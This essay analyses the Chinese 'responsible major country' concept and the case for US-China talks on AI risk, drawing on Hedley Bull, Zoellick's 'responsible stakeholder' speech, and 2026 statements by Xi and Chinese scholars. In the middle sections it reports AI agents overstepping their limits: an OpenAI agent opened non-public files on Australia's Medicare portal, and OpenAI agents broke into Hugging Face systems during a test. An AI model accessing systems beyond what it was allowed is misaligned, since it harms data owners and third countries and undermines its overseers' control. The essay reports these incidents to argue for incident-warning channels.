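# Great-power responsibility: the Chinese argument for talks with the United States on AI risk

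## What does China mean by a "responsible major country"?

Chinese officials and scholars commonly describe China and the United States as the two leading states in artificial intelligence. Many of them conclude that the two governments have special duties to manage the technology's risks and should therefore talk to each other about them. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, made a short version of this argument on 19 May 2026, a few days after Donald Trump's visit to Beijing. According to Geopolitechs' newsletter post *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* (2026), he told reporters that the two countries, as major AI powers, should work together on the technology's development and governance.

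Since the late 1990s Beijing has called China a "responsible major country" (负责任大国, *fuzeren daguo*), meaning roughly a large state that accepts duties to the rest of the world. People inside and outside China have argued ever since about what those duties are and who gets to set them.

The Chinese word for responsibility, 责任 (*zeren*), joins a character for duty to a character for serving in a position. Astrid Nordin and Graham Smith, in *China's Rise and "Responsibility" in the 21st Century*, note that the character for duty contains the sign for money, which ties it to debt. They see the Chinese and European ideas as similar, since in both, being responsible means holding a role and doing what goes with it. On that view, the meaning of "responsible major country" depends on what role a 大国, literally a "big country", holds.

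### Great powers and special responsibilities

Western scholars usually start from Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977), which argued that states can form a society even though no government stands over them. States in such a society recognise some common interests, treat one another as bound by common rules and work through shared institutions, and Bull counted the great powers among those institutions. In his sense, a great power is a strong state that other states, and its own leaders and people, recognise as having "certain special rights and duties". Beverley Loke, in *Unpacking the politics of great power responsibility*, calls this the most visible treatment of the idea in Bull's tradition, the English School of international relations.

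Bull thought that great powers have to manage their relations with one another, and that they can use their weight to give some direction to everyone else's affairs. He said that they sometimes play these roles, not that they do so reliably. He also thought that the arrangement works only while enough other states accept it as legitimate. Sanna Kopra concludes in *China and Great Power Responsibility for Climate Change* that great powers therefore cannot openly write down their privileges, because states reject in principle any formal ranking among themselves.

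Later scholars called the duty half of this "special responsibility", meaning a duty that falls on some states and not others because of their power, past conduct or position. Mlada Bukovansky and five co-authors wrote its history in *Special Responsibilities* (2012), and Kopra draws on them to trace the idea from the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15. There the powers that had defeated Napoleon claimed special rights, and the small states held that the great powers owed them special care in return. In 1945 the UN Charter gave the Security Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and security, and gave five states permanent seats with a veto. China had one of those seats from the beginning, though the People's Republic took it over only in 1971.

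According to a line in the Bukovansky book that Loke quotes, special responsibilities need a group of peers if they rest on reciprocity, because a great power derives them partly from its equals and owes them partly to its equals. This matters for any claim about the responsibilities of a pair of countries. Ian Clark, as Kopra reports, thinks a single dominant state could also carry such duties. Beijing condemns hegemony (霸权), the domination of other states by a powerful one, so it has obvious reasons to prefer the view that requires peers.

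### From the Asian financial crisis to Zoellick

The phrase marked a change of policy. Under Mao Zedong, China saw its duties abroad as supporting revolution and poorer states. It spent 6.9% of its state budget on foreign aid in 1973, according to Chen Zhimin's 2009 essay *International Responsibility and China's Foreign Policy*. Deng Xiaoping, who began the market reforms of the late 1970s, cut aid and held that China's own development would be its great contribution to mankind. In the early 1990s he advised keeping a low profile.

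Chen dates the new idea of a "responsible state" to the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, when Beijing decided not to devalue its currency as others across East Asia collapsed, and lent emergency money to the countries in trouble. *Responsibilities of China as a Major Country and the Belt and Road*, a Chinese study, also puts the start of official usage in the late 1990s. The word had an American source too, and the Chinese phrase was, at least in part, a reply to American demands. Kopra records that William Perry, the US defense secretary, said in 1995 that engagement would make China a responsible member of international society, and that the Clinton administration later spoke of bringing China in with the "privileges and responsibilities of a major power".

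Chen sorts China's duties according to its four roles. As a large developing country, it owes most to its own people, and lifting them out of poverty also serves the world. As a sovereign state, it must keep its treaties, and by the end of 2004 it had joined 267 multilateral ones. As a great power, it must consider how its policies affect others. As a permanent member of the Security Council, it has special responsibilities for peace, which he says it has no excuse to avoid.

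Chen reports a mixed record. In the 1970s China declined to vote on most UN peacekeeping operations. By November 2006 it had 1,665 people serving in eleven of them and was the largest troop contributor among the five permanent members. But it also vetoed UN missions in Guatemala in 1997 and Macedonia in 1999 because both countries had ties with Taiwan, during the same years that it was adopting the language of responsibility. Chen's explanation is that states tend to drop a duty when it conflicts with a core national interest, and he gives the European Union's farm subsidies as another example.

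The best-known American demand that China act responsibly is *Whither China*, a speech that Robert Zoellick, the US deputy secretary of state, gave in New York on 21 September 2005. He said that China had by then joined nearly every important international body, and that Washington should urge it to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the system. He argued that China had grown rich within an international order, and that a state that recognises what an order does for it will work to sustain that order, so China should do so.

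Zoellick then asked China to act against the theft of intellectual property, change its exchange rate policy, and be open about its military spending. He also asked for help with North Korea, Iran and Sudan, and for more money for Iraq and Afghanistan. He said China needed a "peaceful political transition" to make its government accountable to its people, and warned that uncertainty about how China would use its power would lead the United States and others to hedge their relations with China.

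The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations recalls in *Robert Zoellick's Responsible Stakeholder Speech* that Chinese interpreters at first struggled to find a good equivalent for "stakeholder". A commentator in the state newspaper China Daily, in a piece preserved by China Digital Times, praised the speech for showing that President Bush did not want to contain China. Mao Weizhun finds that the speech polarised the debate among Chinese scholars.

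Nordin and Smith describe other Chinese writers who saw talk of "China's responsibility" (中国责任论) as a new version of "China threat" talk, and thought Western governments were looking for a way to restrain China. A commentary on the Almendron website about the debate after the 2008 Beijing Olympics reports that the Chinese mainstream saw a Western conspiracy to exhaust the country's resources. Chen reads the speech more mildly, as an acknowledgement that China now belonged to a system the West dominates and a request that China help protect that system because it too had a large stake in it.

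Suspicion of Zoellick's speech had some basis, though calling the speech a plot goes too far. The United States had done a great deal to write the rules he wanted China to uphold, and nearly every item on his list was already American policy. He later told an audience in Shanghai that the concept also applied to the United States, the European Union, Japan, Russia and India, according to a US diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. The official documents that followed did not dwell on this wider application. Kopra quotes the 2006 US National Security Strategy, which stated that China "must act as a responsible stakeholder", and a 2009 speech in which Zoellick's successor, James Steinberg, called on China to reassure the rest of the world.

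Nordin and Smith describe two views of what makes China responsible: keeping the existing rules, or resisting unfair rules and working for better ones. Le Yucheng, then an assistant foreign minister, took the second view when he defended China's position on Syria in 2012: "Being responsible means keeping to principles and saying 'no' to what is wrong." Nordin and Smith argue that the two camps agree more than they think, because both take responsibility to mean obeying rules and differ only about whose rules. That seems right, and it explains how both sides can use the same word for years without coming closer to agreement.

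### Xi Jinping's major-country diplomacy

When Xi Jinping took over the Communist Party's leadership in November 2012, Chinese analysts still disagreed about how much responsibility China should accept, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Debating a Rising China's Role in International Affairs*, from that winter. The official mood changed under Xi, in what Yan Xuetong, a prominent Chinese theorist whom Nordin and Smith discuss, describes as a move from "keeping a low profile" to "striving for achievement".

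Officials call the new approach "major-country diplomacy with Chinese characteristics". Yu Sui (2018), in *What does Major-Country Diplomacy for the New Era Really Mean?*, presents it as the old independent foreign policy of peace, which will develop to show China's dignity, posture and responsibility as a major country. Yu links duty with standing, much as Bull did, but starts from what China itself should display, whereas Bull put acceptance by other states at the centre.

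In practice the label has covered many policies. Supporters of the Belt and Road Initiative, Xi's programme of infrastructure and trade links abroad, present it as an example of such responsibility, while domestic critics, according to Nordin and Smith, complain that the money should go to poor regions at home. At the World Economic Forum in 2017, Xi defended the Paris climate agreement as a responsibility to future generations. Kopra, writing during Trump's first term, argues that Trump's reluctance to take on climate duties and his rejection of a Pacific trade pact raised China's standing, and that the world began to see China as more responsible than ever before.

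China has also applied the term to its part in the trade war. Decoding China's *Responsible*, an entry in an online dictionary of Party vocabulary, reproduces a press release of 30 April 2025 from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. The commission said that China, in its countermeasures against the United States, had acted as a "responsible major power", defended international rules and given other countries more time to deal with American bullying. The term fits emergency lending, peacekeeping and trade retaliation equally well, so it is not much help in predicting what China will do next.

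Some scholars conclude that the phrase was always meant to improve China's image. *Strategy, identity construction, & China's quest for influence*, a study of how officials used it from the mid-1990s to 2012, finds that they adopted it to weaken foreign opposition to China's rise and so gain influence. This may well be right about the motive, but that doesn't settle much, since Chen, who writes sympathetically, also thinks that states take on international duties mainly out of interest. For him the question is whether other states share that interest.

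### Why "major country"

The Chinese term 大国 does not contain a word for "power", and it has no fixed English equivalent. Chen writes "great power", as do many scholars. The planning agency's press release uses "major power", and the English version of a speech that Xi gave at the Boao Forum in 2021 uses "big countries". The Foreign Ministry prefers "major country". Its English title for a 2012 speech by Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, refers to a new type of relations "between major countries". Thomas Donilon, President Obama's national security adviser, took up the theme in March 2013 and called it a "new model of relations between an existing power and an emerging one".

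One has to infer from usage why China prefers "major country" to "great power". The plainest reason is that "major country" is the more literal translation, since neither character in 大国 means power. But officials also choose words with foreign listeners in mind. Chen recounts that the government adopted the slogan "peaceful rise" after 2003 and removed it from official documents within months, because the word "rise" confused people abroad. "Great power" would be worse, because it brings to mind the European states that divided up other people's territory, including China's. It would also be awkward alongside "power politics", which Foreign Minister Wang Yi, in a January 2024 speech, named together with hegemonism as things that China opposes.

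"Great power" also implies the privileges that Bull described, while "major country" refers only to size and importance. A major country can still be a developing one, which matters because, as Kopra shows, the Chinese government has long relied on its developing status to limit what others may ask of it. In March 2017, apparently for a similar reason, Wang said that people should be talking about responsibility rather than leadership (China Daily, 2017).

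The translation softens the idea of rank without removing it. In the 2021 speech, Xi said that big countries should behave "in a manner befitting their status", which implies that other countries lack that status. Beijing also applies the term to the United States. In the Senate Democrats' transcript *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Xi Jinping of China in Beijing* (2026), Xi asks through an interpreter whether the two countries can create "a new paradigm of major country relations", and refers to Trump and himself as leaders of major countries. At the banquet that followed, he said that both sides should rise to a "historic responsibility", according to Zhao Jia's China Daily report *Xi* (2026). That passage concerned relations between the two countries as a whole and did not mention AI.

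Chinese diplomats have nonetheless handled AI as part of those relations. When the two governments first held talks on the subject, in 2024, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, Geopolitechs notes, and the agencies that usually negotiate on AI governance came in support. The contacts between leaders and officials that frame the argument over AI are these, the last of them still to come:

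- **14 May 2024, Geneva:** officials hold the first government-to-government talks on AI.
- **16 November 2024, Lima:** Xi and Joe Biden affirm that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **30 October 2025, Busan:** Xi and Trump hold their first meeting of Trump's second term.
- **14 May 2026, Beijing:** Xi and Trump discuss AI and, by the Chinese account, agree to open government talks on it.
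- **September 2026, Washington:** the two sides agree on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and on talks that Beijing calls the China–US AI Dialogue and Washington the Super Intelligence Dialogue.
- **November 2026, Shenzhen:** Xi and Trump are due to meet again when China hosts the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

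## Why would leading in AI create a duty to talk?

Guo Jiakun told reporters that two major AI powers should work together, but he did not explain why being a major AI power would create that duty. Chinese scholars supply most of the reasoning, though no single text contains the whole argument.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), comes closest to explaining why leading in AI would create a duty to talk. CISS posted her essay, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, on 14 May 2026, the day Xi and Trump met in Beijing. Xiao (2026) wrote that both countries "have a responsibility to mitigate AI-related risks" because they are the two leading AI powers, so their decisions will shape the risks that advanced AI poses to everyone. She added that no country can manage the most serious of those risks alone,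 because trouble in one country can spread quickly to others.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank, made a stronger claim the day before, in a long paper on how the two countries can coexist. Shi, in *How China and the US can coexist peacefully*, reported that the paper came out on the day Trump landed, and that Xi used its central phrase, "constructive strategic stability", in the talks that followed. *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), as translated on the Sinocism site, opens by claiming that the old international order is breaking down before a new one exists. CICIR notes that the last few changes of order followed great wars, and concludes that peace depends on whether China and the United States can find a way to get along.

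The researchers cite AI as one of several new technologies that carry new risks. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, summarised the passage in English in its newsletter post *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). According to that summary, the researchers warn that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. They also say that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to move other countries towards an effective system of governance. The word "only" is important to this argument, but it comes from Concordia's paraphrase, not a quotation, so it is best not to rely heavily on it.

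Scholars at Xiao's centre had reached a similar conclusion in October 2024, before the Lima meeting. In *Aiding one and all*, Sun and Sun (2024) wrote that the United States led in chips, cloud computing and number of models, while China led in computer vision and generative AI patents. They said the two governments "should shoulder more responsibilities" than companies or social organisations, and share a duty to help developing countries benefit from AI. They did not explain why these strengths would create those duties.

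Li Zhigang of Peking University made the general argument that major countries bear a heavier responsibility for the future of the world because their choices have more influence on it. The argument appears in *“特朗普现象”与中国的战略选择* ("The 'Trump phenomenon' and China's strategic choices"), an article about Trump's first election that has nothing to do with AI (Li 2017).

Put together, the argument runs like this:

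1. China and the United States lead the world in AI.
2. What Beijing and Washington decide about AI shapes the risk that every country faces.
3. Only these two states have the capacity, resources and convening power to bring other states into an effective system of rules.
4. A state that shapes a common danger, or has unusual power to reduce it, has a special responsibility to reduce it.
5. So China and the United States each have a special responsibility to reduce the risks of AI.
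6. Neither of them can do this well enough without the other.
7. So they should talk to each other about it.

Steps 1 to 5 would give each government plenty to do at home, but none of them involves a meeting. The case for talks depends on step 6, which Chinese writers usually state in one sentence without elaborating.

### Three grounds for a duty

Step 4 is the moral one, and writers may accept it for quite different reasons. In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), the Oxford political philosopher David Miller asked who should put things right when people are in trouble and several others could help. It might be whoever caused the trouble, whoever is to blame for it, whoever is best able to help, or whoever belongs to the same community as the victims. Miller thought that each answer, applied alone, goes wrong in some cases. He proposed that any of these connections can make someone responsible,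 and that when several people have a connection, the strongest one should count most.

Miller was mainly concerned with harm that has already happened. Much of the risk from AI lies in the future, so "causing" has to include creating a danger. Chinese writers also argue that no solution will work without the two countries, a ground that Miller did not list separately.

Someone has a duty for having caused a risk only if their conduct increased the danger. They owe it specifically to the people in danger to stop, warn them and repair any damage. Xiao doesn't accuse either government of having caused anything. Her remark that decisions in Beijing and Washington shape everyone's risk sounds like an appeal to this kind of duty, but a government can also shape a risk by reducing it.

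Li Yan, who directs the president's office at CICIR, thinks Washington let a handful of companies, and sometimes individuals, decide where AI research should go. Li (2026), in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, blames this approach for concentrating power and leaving regulation behind. He was writing about Mythos, a model that the American AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, Chinese observers conclude that if Washington is truly worried about frontier AI, it should first strengthen its own governance instead of racing ahead.

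If the duty comes from causing the risk, this objection is serious, because it makes the duty mostly American and the remedy domestic regulation. A Chinese writer can reply that China contributes to the risk too, even if not equally. Chinese companies publish the weights of powerful models, the numbers that make a model work, and nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them. But this reply requires admitting that China is a source of the danger, which official Chinese statements about responsibility rarely do.

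A state's ability to reduce the risk is a different ground for a duty. It requires no fault, only that the state can help without taking on an unreasonable burden. Sun Chenghao relies on this ground in a CISS report of June 2026, where he writes that cooperation between the two countries reflects "the responsibilities that arise from" their capabilities in innovation, industry and international influence. The quotation comes from the English edition, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The matching sentence in the Chinese edition, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, has no word for responsibility and describes cooperation as a requirement (要求) that rests on the same capabilities. The difference is small, but a requirement, unlike a responsibility, could be a matter of prudence rather than something owed.

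Capability is a problematic basis for a duty to talk because a country that is good at building AI may not be good at making it safe. It can lead in models and have few officials who understand them. Xiao herself wrote in September that both governments still need to build considerable capacity for AI safety. Even so, each government alone can license, inspect or halt the laboratories on its own territory. That power is enough to create a duty to govern those laboratories, though not necessarily a duty to talk.

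The remaining argument for a duty is that both countries are indispensable. Sun writes that no effective global framework can function without them, which is easy to believe. But a state can be indispensable merely because it could wreck an agreement by staying out. That gives it bargaining power. It has a duty only if we also assume that using this power to block something everyone needs would be wrong.

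CICIR's claim that only the United States and China can bring other countries along is harder to defend. Britain convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in 2023, and both countries signed its declaration, as Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) note in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. China brought 38 countries into its new World AI Cooperation Organization without the United States, according to *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন* ("Geopolitical strains in the 'governance' of AI"), a column in the Bangladeshi daily Prothom Alo. Su and Jia (2025), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, object to the two-player picture itself. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), they argue that people who think about AI through the American–Soviet rivalry may oversimplify the world and overlook everyone else.

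A fair reply is that the meetings convened by others produced declarations but did not stop any laboratory from doing anything. This supports Sun's point that both countries must take part, but not CICIR's stronger one. It also leaves open where they should take part, since a state could do its share at the United Nations without holding a bilateral meeting.

### An American agent on an Australian portal

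A case from June 2026 shows how far these grounds apply. An OpenAI agent, a program that does computer tasks on its own, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September.

OpenAI ran the agent, so it had caused the problem. It owed Australia a warning as soon as it knew, a full account of which files the agent had opened, and help closing the gap. If any of the files held patients' records, it owed those patients something too, and probably had to go through the Australian government to reach them.

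The American government's duty came from its authority over OpenAI, which ran the agent. It could have required the company to contain its agents and report intrusions quickly. International law has long had a similar rule. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The court said that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. Governments disagree about how far this rule applies to computer networks, and it would bind Washington only once Washington knew about the intrusion. Albania was not a great power, and its duty to warn came from its knowledge and its control of territory rather than from leadership.

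Australia was the victim, but it still had a duty to its citizens to secure the portal and tell anyone whose data the agent had seen. It was also indispensable, since nobody else could repair an Australian government system.

China owed no more in this case than any bystander would. It had not caused the intrusion, could not have prevented it, and had no part in the remedy. Talks between Beijing and Washington would have helped Canberra only if they had led Washington to supervise its companies more closely. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September does not include Australia.

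The case does support Xiao's point about decisions in the leading countries, because an American company, under American rules, created a risk for Australia, which had no say in those rules. It follows that the United States had a duty towards Australia. If leading in AI creates special duties, many of them are owed to third countries, and the leading countries could meet every month without fulfilling them.

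But if the portal had belonged to China's health insurance system, the Chinese authorities would have found an intruder from an American address reading files on Chinese citizens. They would have had to decide whether this was a malfunction or espionage, at a time when the two governments already accuse each other of cyberattacks. OpenAI's apology might not have persuaded them that it was a malfunction. The lack of a direct line of communication between the two governments would then have been dangerous in itself.

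### What makes talks necessary

A duty to reduce risk at home creates a duty to talk only if another premise is added. Chinese writers offer three: the risks cross borders, one side may mistake the other's accident for an attack, and each side will hold back only if the other does. Each premise supports a different kind of conversation.

The most common version of the argument is that AI risks cross borders. Taken alone, it is the least helpful, because those risks would shrink without any diplomacy if every government contained its own laboratories. Talks could, however, remedy gaps in either country's safeguards. Criminals or terrorists will use whichever capable model has the poorest safeguards, so strict rules in one country lose much of their value if a model from the other is freely available. Cai, in *超越“修昔底德陷阱”？* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides trap'?"), argues that AI makes the security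 of the two countries more interdependent and strengthens actors other than states. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the aim of the new talks in May as stopping powerful models from reaching such actors. Both governments have an interest in preventing this, and neither can do so alone.

A sceptic could suggest that the two countries set good rules in parallel and read about each other's in the press, but published rules would not show them which safeguards have failed in practice. Governments share that sort of information in private, if at all. Siddiqui and colleagues do offer some support for the sceptic's approach. They compared 44 government and corporate documents from the two countries, all from 2024 or earlier, and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy.

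The best argument for a direct line is that a government could mistake an accident for an attack. Xiao warns that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, governments will find it harder to tell a malfunction from deliberate hostility. Only the suspected government can explain what happened on its side, and the government deciding whether to retaliate most needs to hear that explanation, so a multilateral forum would not work as well. Dong Ting, also of CISS, recalls in the Chinese edition that during the Cuban missile crisis the Americans took nearly twelve hours to decode one vital letter from Khrushchev. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline in 1963 and first used it during the 1967 Middle East war. By her account, it settled no Cold War disputes, but several times it gave leaders a few hours in which they did not have to react.

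The obvious worry is that a government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. Qi Haotian of Peking University, another contributor to the report, has an answer of sorts. He would give the channel one narrow job, to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real, local, disguised or still spreading, and would keep it away from deciding who is to blame. Each side would send a minimum set of facts:

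- when the incident took place
- which sectors it affected
- how confident the sender is about its source
- any signs of disguise
- what the sender has done to stop it spreading

The other side can check several of these against its own records, which makes the message worth more than a bare denial.

This is the strongest form of step 6, but it depends rather little on the rest of the argument. India and Pakistan would need such a line too if an AI agent from one got into the other's power grid. Any two armed rivals who suspect each other have the same reason to talk, whether or not they lead in AI. Countries that lead in AI have more reason, because their companies' agents are more likely than others to cause such an incident and the consequences of a mistake would be worse.

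The last version concerns restraint. Suppose each government can either hold back its most powerful systems or race, and each fears being the only one to hold back. If each would most like to race while the other holds back, each will race whatever it expects the other to do. Talking won't change that, so they would need inspections or penalties. If each would prefer that both hold back, and races only for fear of losing, they need reassurance, and talks can provide some.

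President Trump has said that regulating AI would help China overtake the United States. In Beijing, Qi thinks the military competition is closer to the bad case. In an ordinary security dilemma, two states that want only safety frighten each other. Qi says this competition is worse because both sides hope the new technology will change things in their favour. He admits that understanding a shared risk is not enough to break a cycle of mutual suspicion, but he still thinks major countries have a responsibility to address the problem early, since armies have usually adopted new technologies before anyone has agreed rules for them.

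In the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, objects that China has already rejected a slowdown, and that AI differs from Soviet nuclear weapons because nobody could check whether China kept its word: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing the same week that there was a growing need for cooperation, but this doesn't answer the point about verification. Samm Sacks, a scholar at Johns Hopkins, comes closer to answering it. She thinks a formal agreement may be almost impossible, and that the two leaders need only acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries.

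David Sacks has a good case against promises to slow down but a much weaker one against exchanging warnings, because a government loses nothing by receiving a false warning as long as it keeps monitoring for itself. So the extra premise supports a duty to keep a communication channel open and to discuss how the most dangerous models spread. It doesn't support a duty to negotiate mutual restraint unless someone finds a way to verify that restraint.

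### Are there only two leaders?

The argument depends on China and the United States being ahead of all other countries in AI. By the usual measures they are, though the United States also leads China. The Prothom Alo column cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which put private investment in AI in 2025 at 286 billion dollars in the United States and 12 billion in China, and counted 59 notable models from American developers and 35 from Chinese ones. The investment figures leave out state money, which matters more in China.

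The gap between the United States and China is smaller in model performance than in money. Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (September 2026). That month, SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* reported Xiaomi's claim that its best model scored 46.3 on the same index. Xiaomi's comparison put two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, at 45 and 44. All three Chinese models have open weights, and China may have closed models that do better. A gap of about twelve points is not trivial, and index points don't convert neatly into months of lead.

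Xiao's September essay, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), describes the shock in Silicon Valley when Kimi K3 was released and came so close to American models. Some in Washington suspected that Chinese companies had achieved this partly by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. If so, Chinese laboratories working unaided are further behind than the scores suggest.

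If the American lead over China in AI were very large, Washington could control the most dangerous capabilities by itself for some years, and CICIR would be wrong to count two indispensable states. A small gap makes China a necessary partner but raises the American fear of losing the lead. In *Before parity*, a writer in China Books Review draws the opposite lesson to Beijing's, that the United States has a narrow window to shape the rules before China catches up and should offer cooperation on conditions. For models that anyone can download, the gap mostly means delay, since an open Chinese model may soon do what the best American ones do today. On balance, the evidence supports two leaders, with the United States clearly ahead.

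The United States and China still depend on others for technology they need. The most advanced chips come largely from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company. So the claim that nobody else has the capacity to affect AI is false, even if nobody else builds the leading models. But acting on that claim may make it truer. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, worries that countries outside the contest will lose influence over the rules if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race, and Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, writes that the rest of the world already has little say. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University therefore says that global governance of AI cannot become a closed club of a few technological powers.

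The more awkward objection is that companies, not states, lead in AI. Anthropic chose which governments could use Mythos, and the American and British governments were among those it chose. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, who wrote the CISS report's chapter on artificial general intelligence, says the American path depends heavily on a few big companies, while the Chinese state coordinates more. Xiao calls the result an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities know most about the risks, but only governments can make policy and handle a national crisis. Diplomats from the two countries could therefore meet in good faith but know too little to tell each other anything useful.

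Governments have been closing part of that gap by taking control of releases. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) describes how Washington now uses export controls to decide which American models go to the public, which go only to approved users and which go to nobody. He says that China is moving the same way and would require its most capable models to stay closed. If he is right, decisions in Beijing and Washington shape everyone's risk more directly than they did when Sun Chenghao and Sun Yuhan wrote in 2024. Government control also strengthens the causal ground, because a government that approves a release shares responsibility for what follows.

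Companies still have to be part of any useful exchange. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Xiao reports that the defenders contained the agents with help from an open model made by Z.ai, a Chinese company. She takes this to show the value of international cooperation, but anyone could download the model, and no government had to agree to anything. Her practical proposal, which fits the problem better, is to start with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies on each side and regular channels between those agencies and the people who understand the systems.

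## Who in China makes the claim, and do they agree on who owes what?

Xi Jinping is the most senior person to make the claim about AI. At his welcoming ceremony at the White House on 24 September 2026, he called China and the United States "leading nations in artificial intelligence" and said, "We have both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good." He added that AI should stay under human control and serve people's well-being. The quotations come from *Full text* (2026), the English version published by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xiao Qian and the researchers at CICIR had published much fuller versions of the argument in May, but a president's prepared speech commits the Chinese government at least to its wording, which a scholar's essay does not.

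People in China use the language of great-power responsibility for different purposes. Some say that China and the United States share the duty, others accuse Washington of neglecting its part, and a few say that China is already doing the work alone. Xi has used this language both to describe a shared duty and to reproach Washington within a span of about ten weeks.

### What Xi said, and where he said it

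The Chinese text of the speech differs from the English in ways that affect who owes what. Yicai, a Shanghai business news outlet, published it as *习近平在白宫欢迎仪式上的致辞* (2026) ("Xi Jinping's address at the White House welcoming ceremony"). Xi said 人工智能大国, "AI major countries", where the English has "leading nations in artificial intelligence". The word 大国, "major country", also appears in the Chinese for "responsible major country". The Chinese for "manage" is 管控, which means both managing and controlling. "For good" has no exact counterpart, because 好 in this position means doing a thing properly.

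The English version also has a "we" that the Chinese lacks. In a literal translation, Xi said that China and the United States are both AI major countries, and have the capability and also the responsibility to develop AI properly and control it properly. He didn't use the word 共同, "jointly", though he used it about AI later that day. He could have meant that each country is responsible for the AI it builds, which would not require Beijing and Washington to meet, or that the two share a single duty. The rest of the passage favours a shared duty, because Xi was urging cooperation and had just said that many of the world's problems would be hard to solve without it. Sun Chenghao and CICIR had already made the same argument about AI in particular.

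Near the start of the speech, Xi also said that the two countries "shoulder a historic responsibility" for human progress. The Chinese word there is 重任, a weighty task, which is not the word he used about AI, and the remark was not specifically about AI. Because the English has "responsibility" in both places, people who read only the English may think Xi was making one long argument. About AI, he said only that the two countries have the capability and the responsibility, and he did not say whether one follows from the other.

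Xi then held closed talks with Trump, and the word responsibility no longer appears in what Beijing published. In Xinhua's Chinese readout, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump"), he again calls both countries major AI powers (人工智能大国). He says that they compete but have even more room to cooperate, and that each should use its own strengths rather than guard against the other. He also says they "can" (可以) continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. A readout is a summary, so Xi may have spoken of duty in the room, but officials chose to include an offer to talk and a call for human control.

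Chinese translators also translated 人工智能大国 in different ways. In the Foreign Ministry's English readout, which Stan (2026) quotes at length in *'Always under human control'*, Xi says that both countries "have strong AI capabilities". Xinhua's *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) has "both major countries in AI", and the speech has "leading nations", so the phrase received three English versions in about a day. The ministry's version is the most modest, because it describes what the two countries can do and drops the suggestion of rank. The text doesn't show whether the ministry did this on purpose, but it fits the official preference for English words that don't sound like a claim to privilege.

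Trump had given his own account of China's position a few hours earlier. He posted that he wanted to leave "Super Intelligence", his name for AI, "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." This is hard to reconcile with Xi's call at the ceremony for the two countries to control AI properly. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasted Xi's openness to limits with Trump's long opposition to guardrails. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026), an unnamed American official saw Xi's remarks as a sign of growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology.

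According to the Chinese account, though, Trump also said in the talks that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. Stan reported that the White House had published no readout by the next morning, so only Beijing's version was available.

The same division between public speech and private talks appeared when Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. At a three-way summit with Vladimir Putin, Xi said that in the global village "major countries shoulder special responsibilities", according to Xinhua's *Xi says positive interaction between major countries not an option* (2026). This is almost exactly the language of the English School. But he was speaking about major countries in general, including Russia, which is not generally counted among the leaders in AI. The duty he described comes from being a major country, regardless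 of its AI capability.

Xi met Trump separately that afternoon. According to the Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), he said that the two countries "should" (应当) communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The word 责任 ("responsibility") is again missing. "Should" can express a duty, but diplomats use it for almost any recommendation, and in the same remarks Xi recommended a longer list of joint projects and a shorter list of problems. Xi therefore made a stronger claim about responsibility in public than the one Beijing reports him making to Trump.

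### The Foreign Ministry and its diplomats

Guo Jiakun gave the ministry's plainest version of the claim on 19 May, four months before Xi's speech. According to Xinhua's English report, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he said that China and the United States "need to work together" on AI "as two leading AI powers". He was answering a question at a daily briefing, where a spokesman gives the government's line and seldom argues for it, and he didn't mention responsibility in Xinhua's English version.

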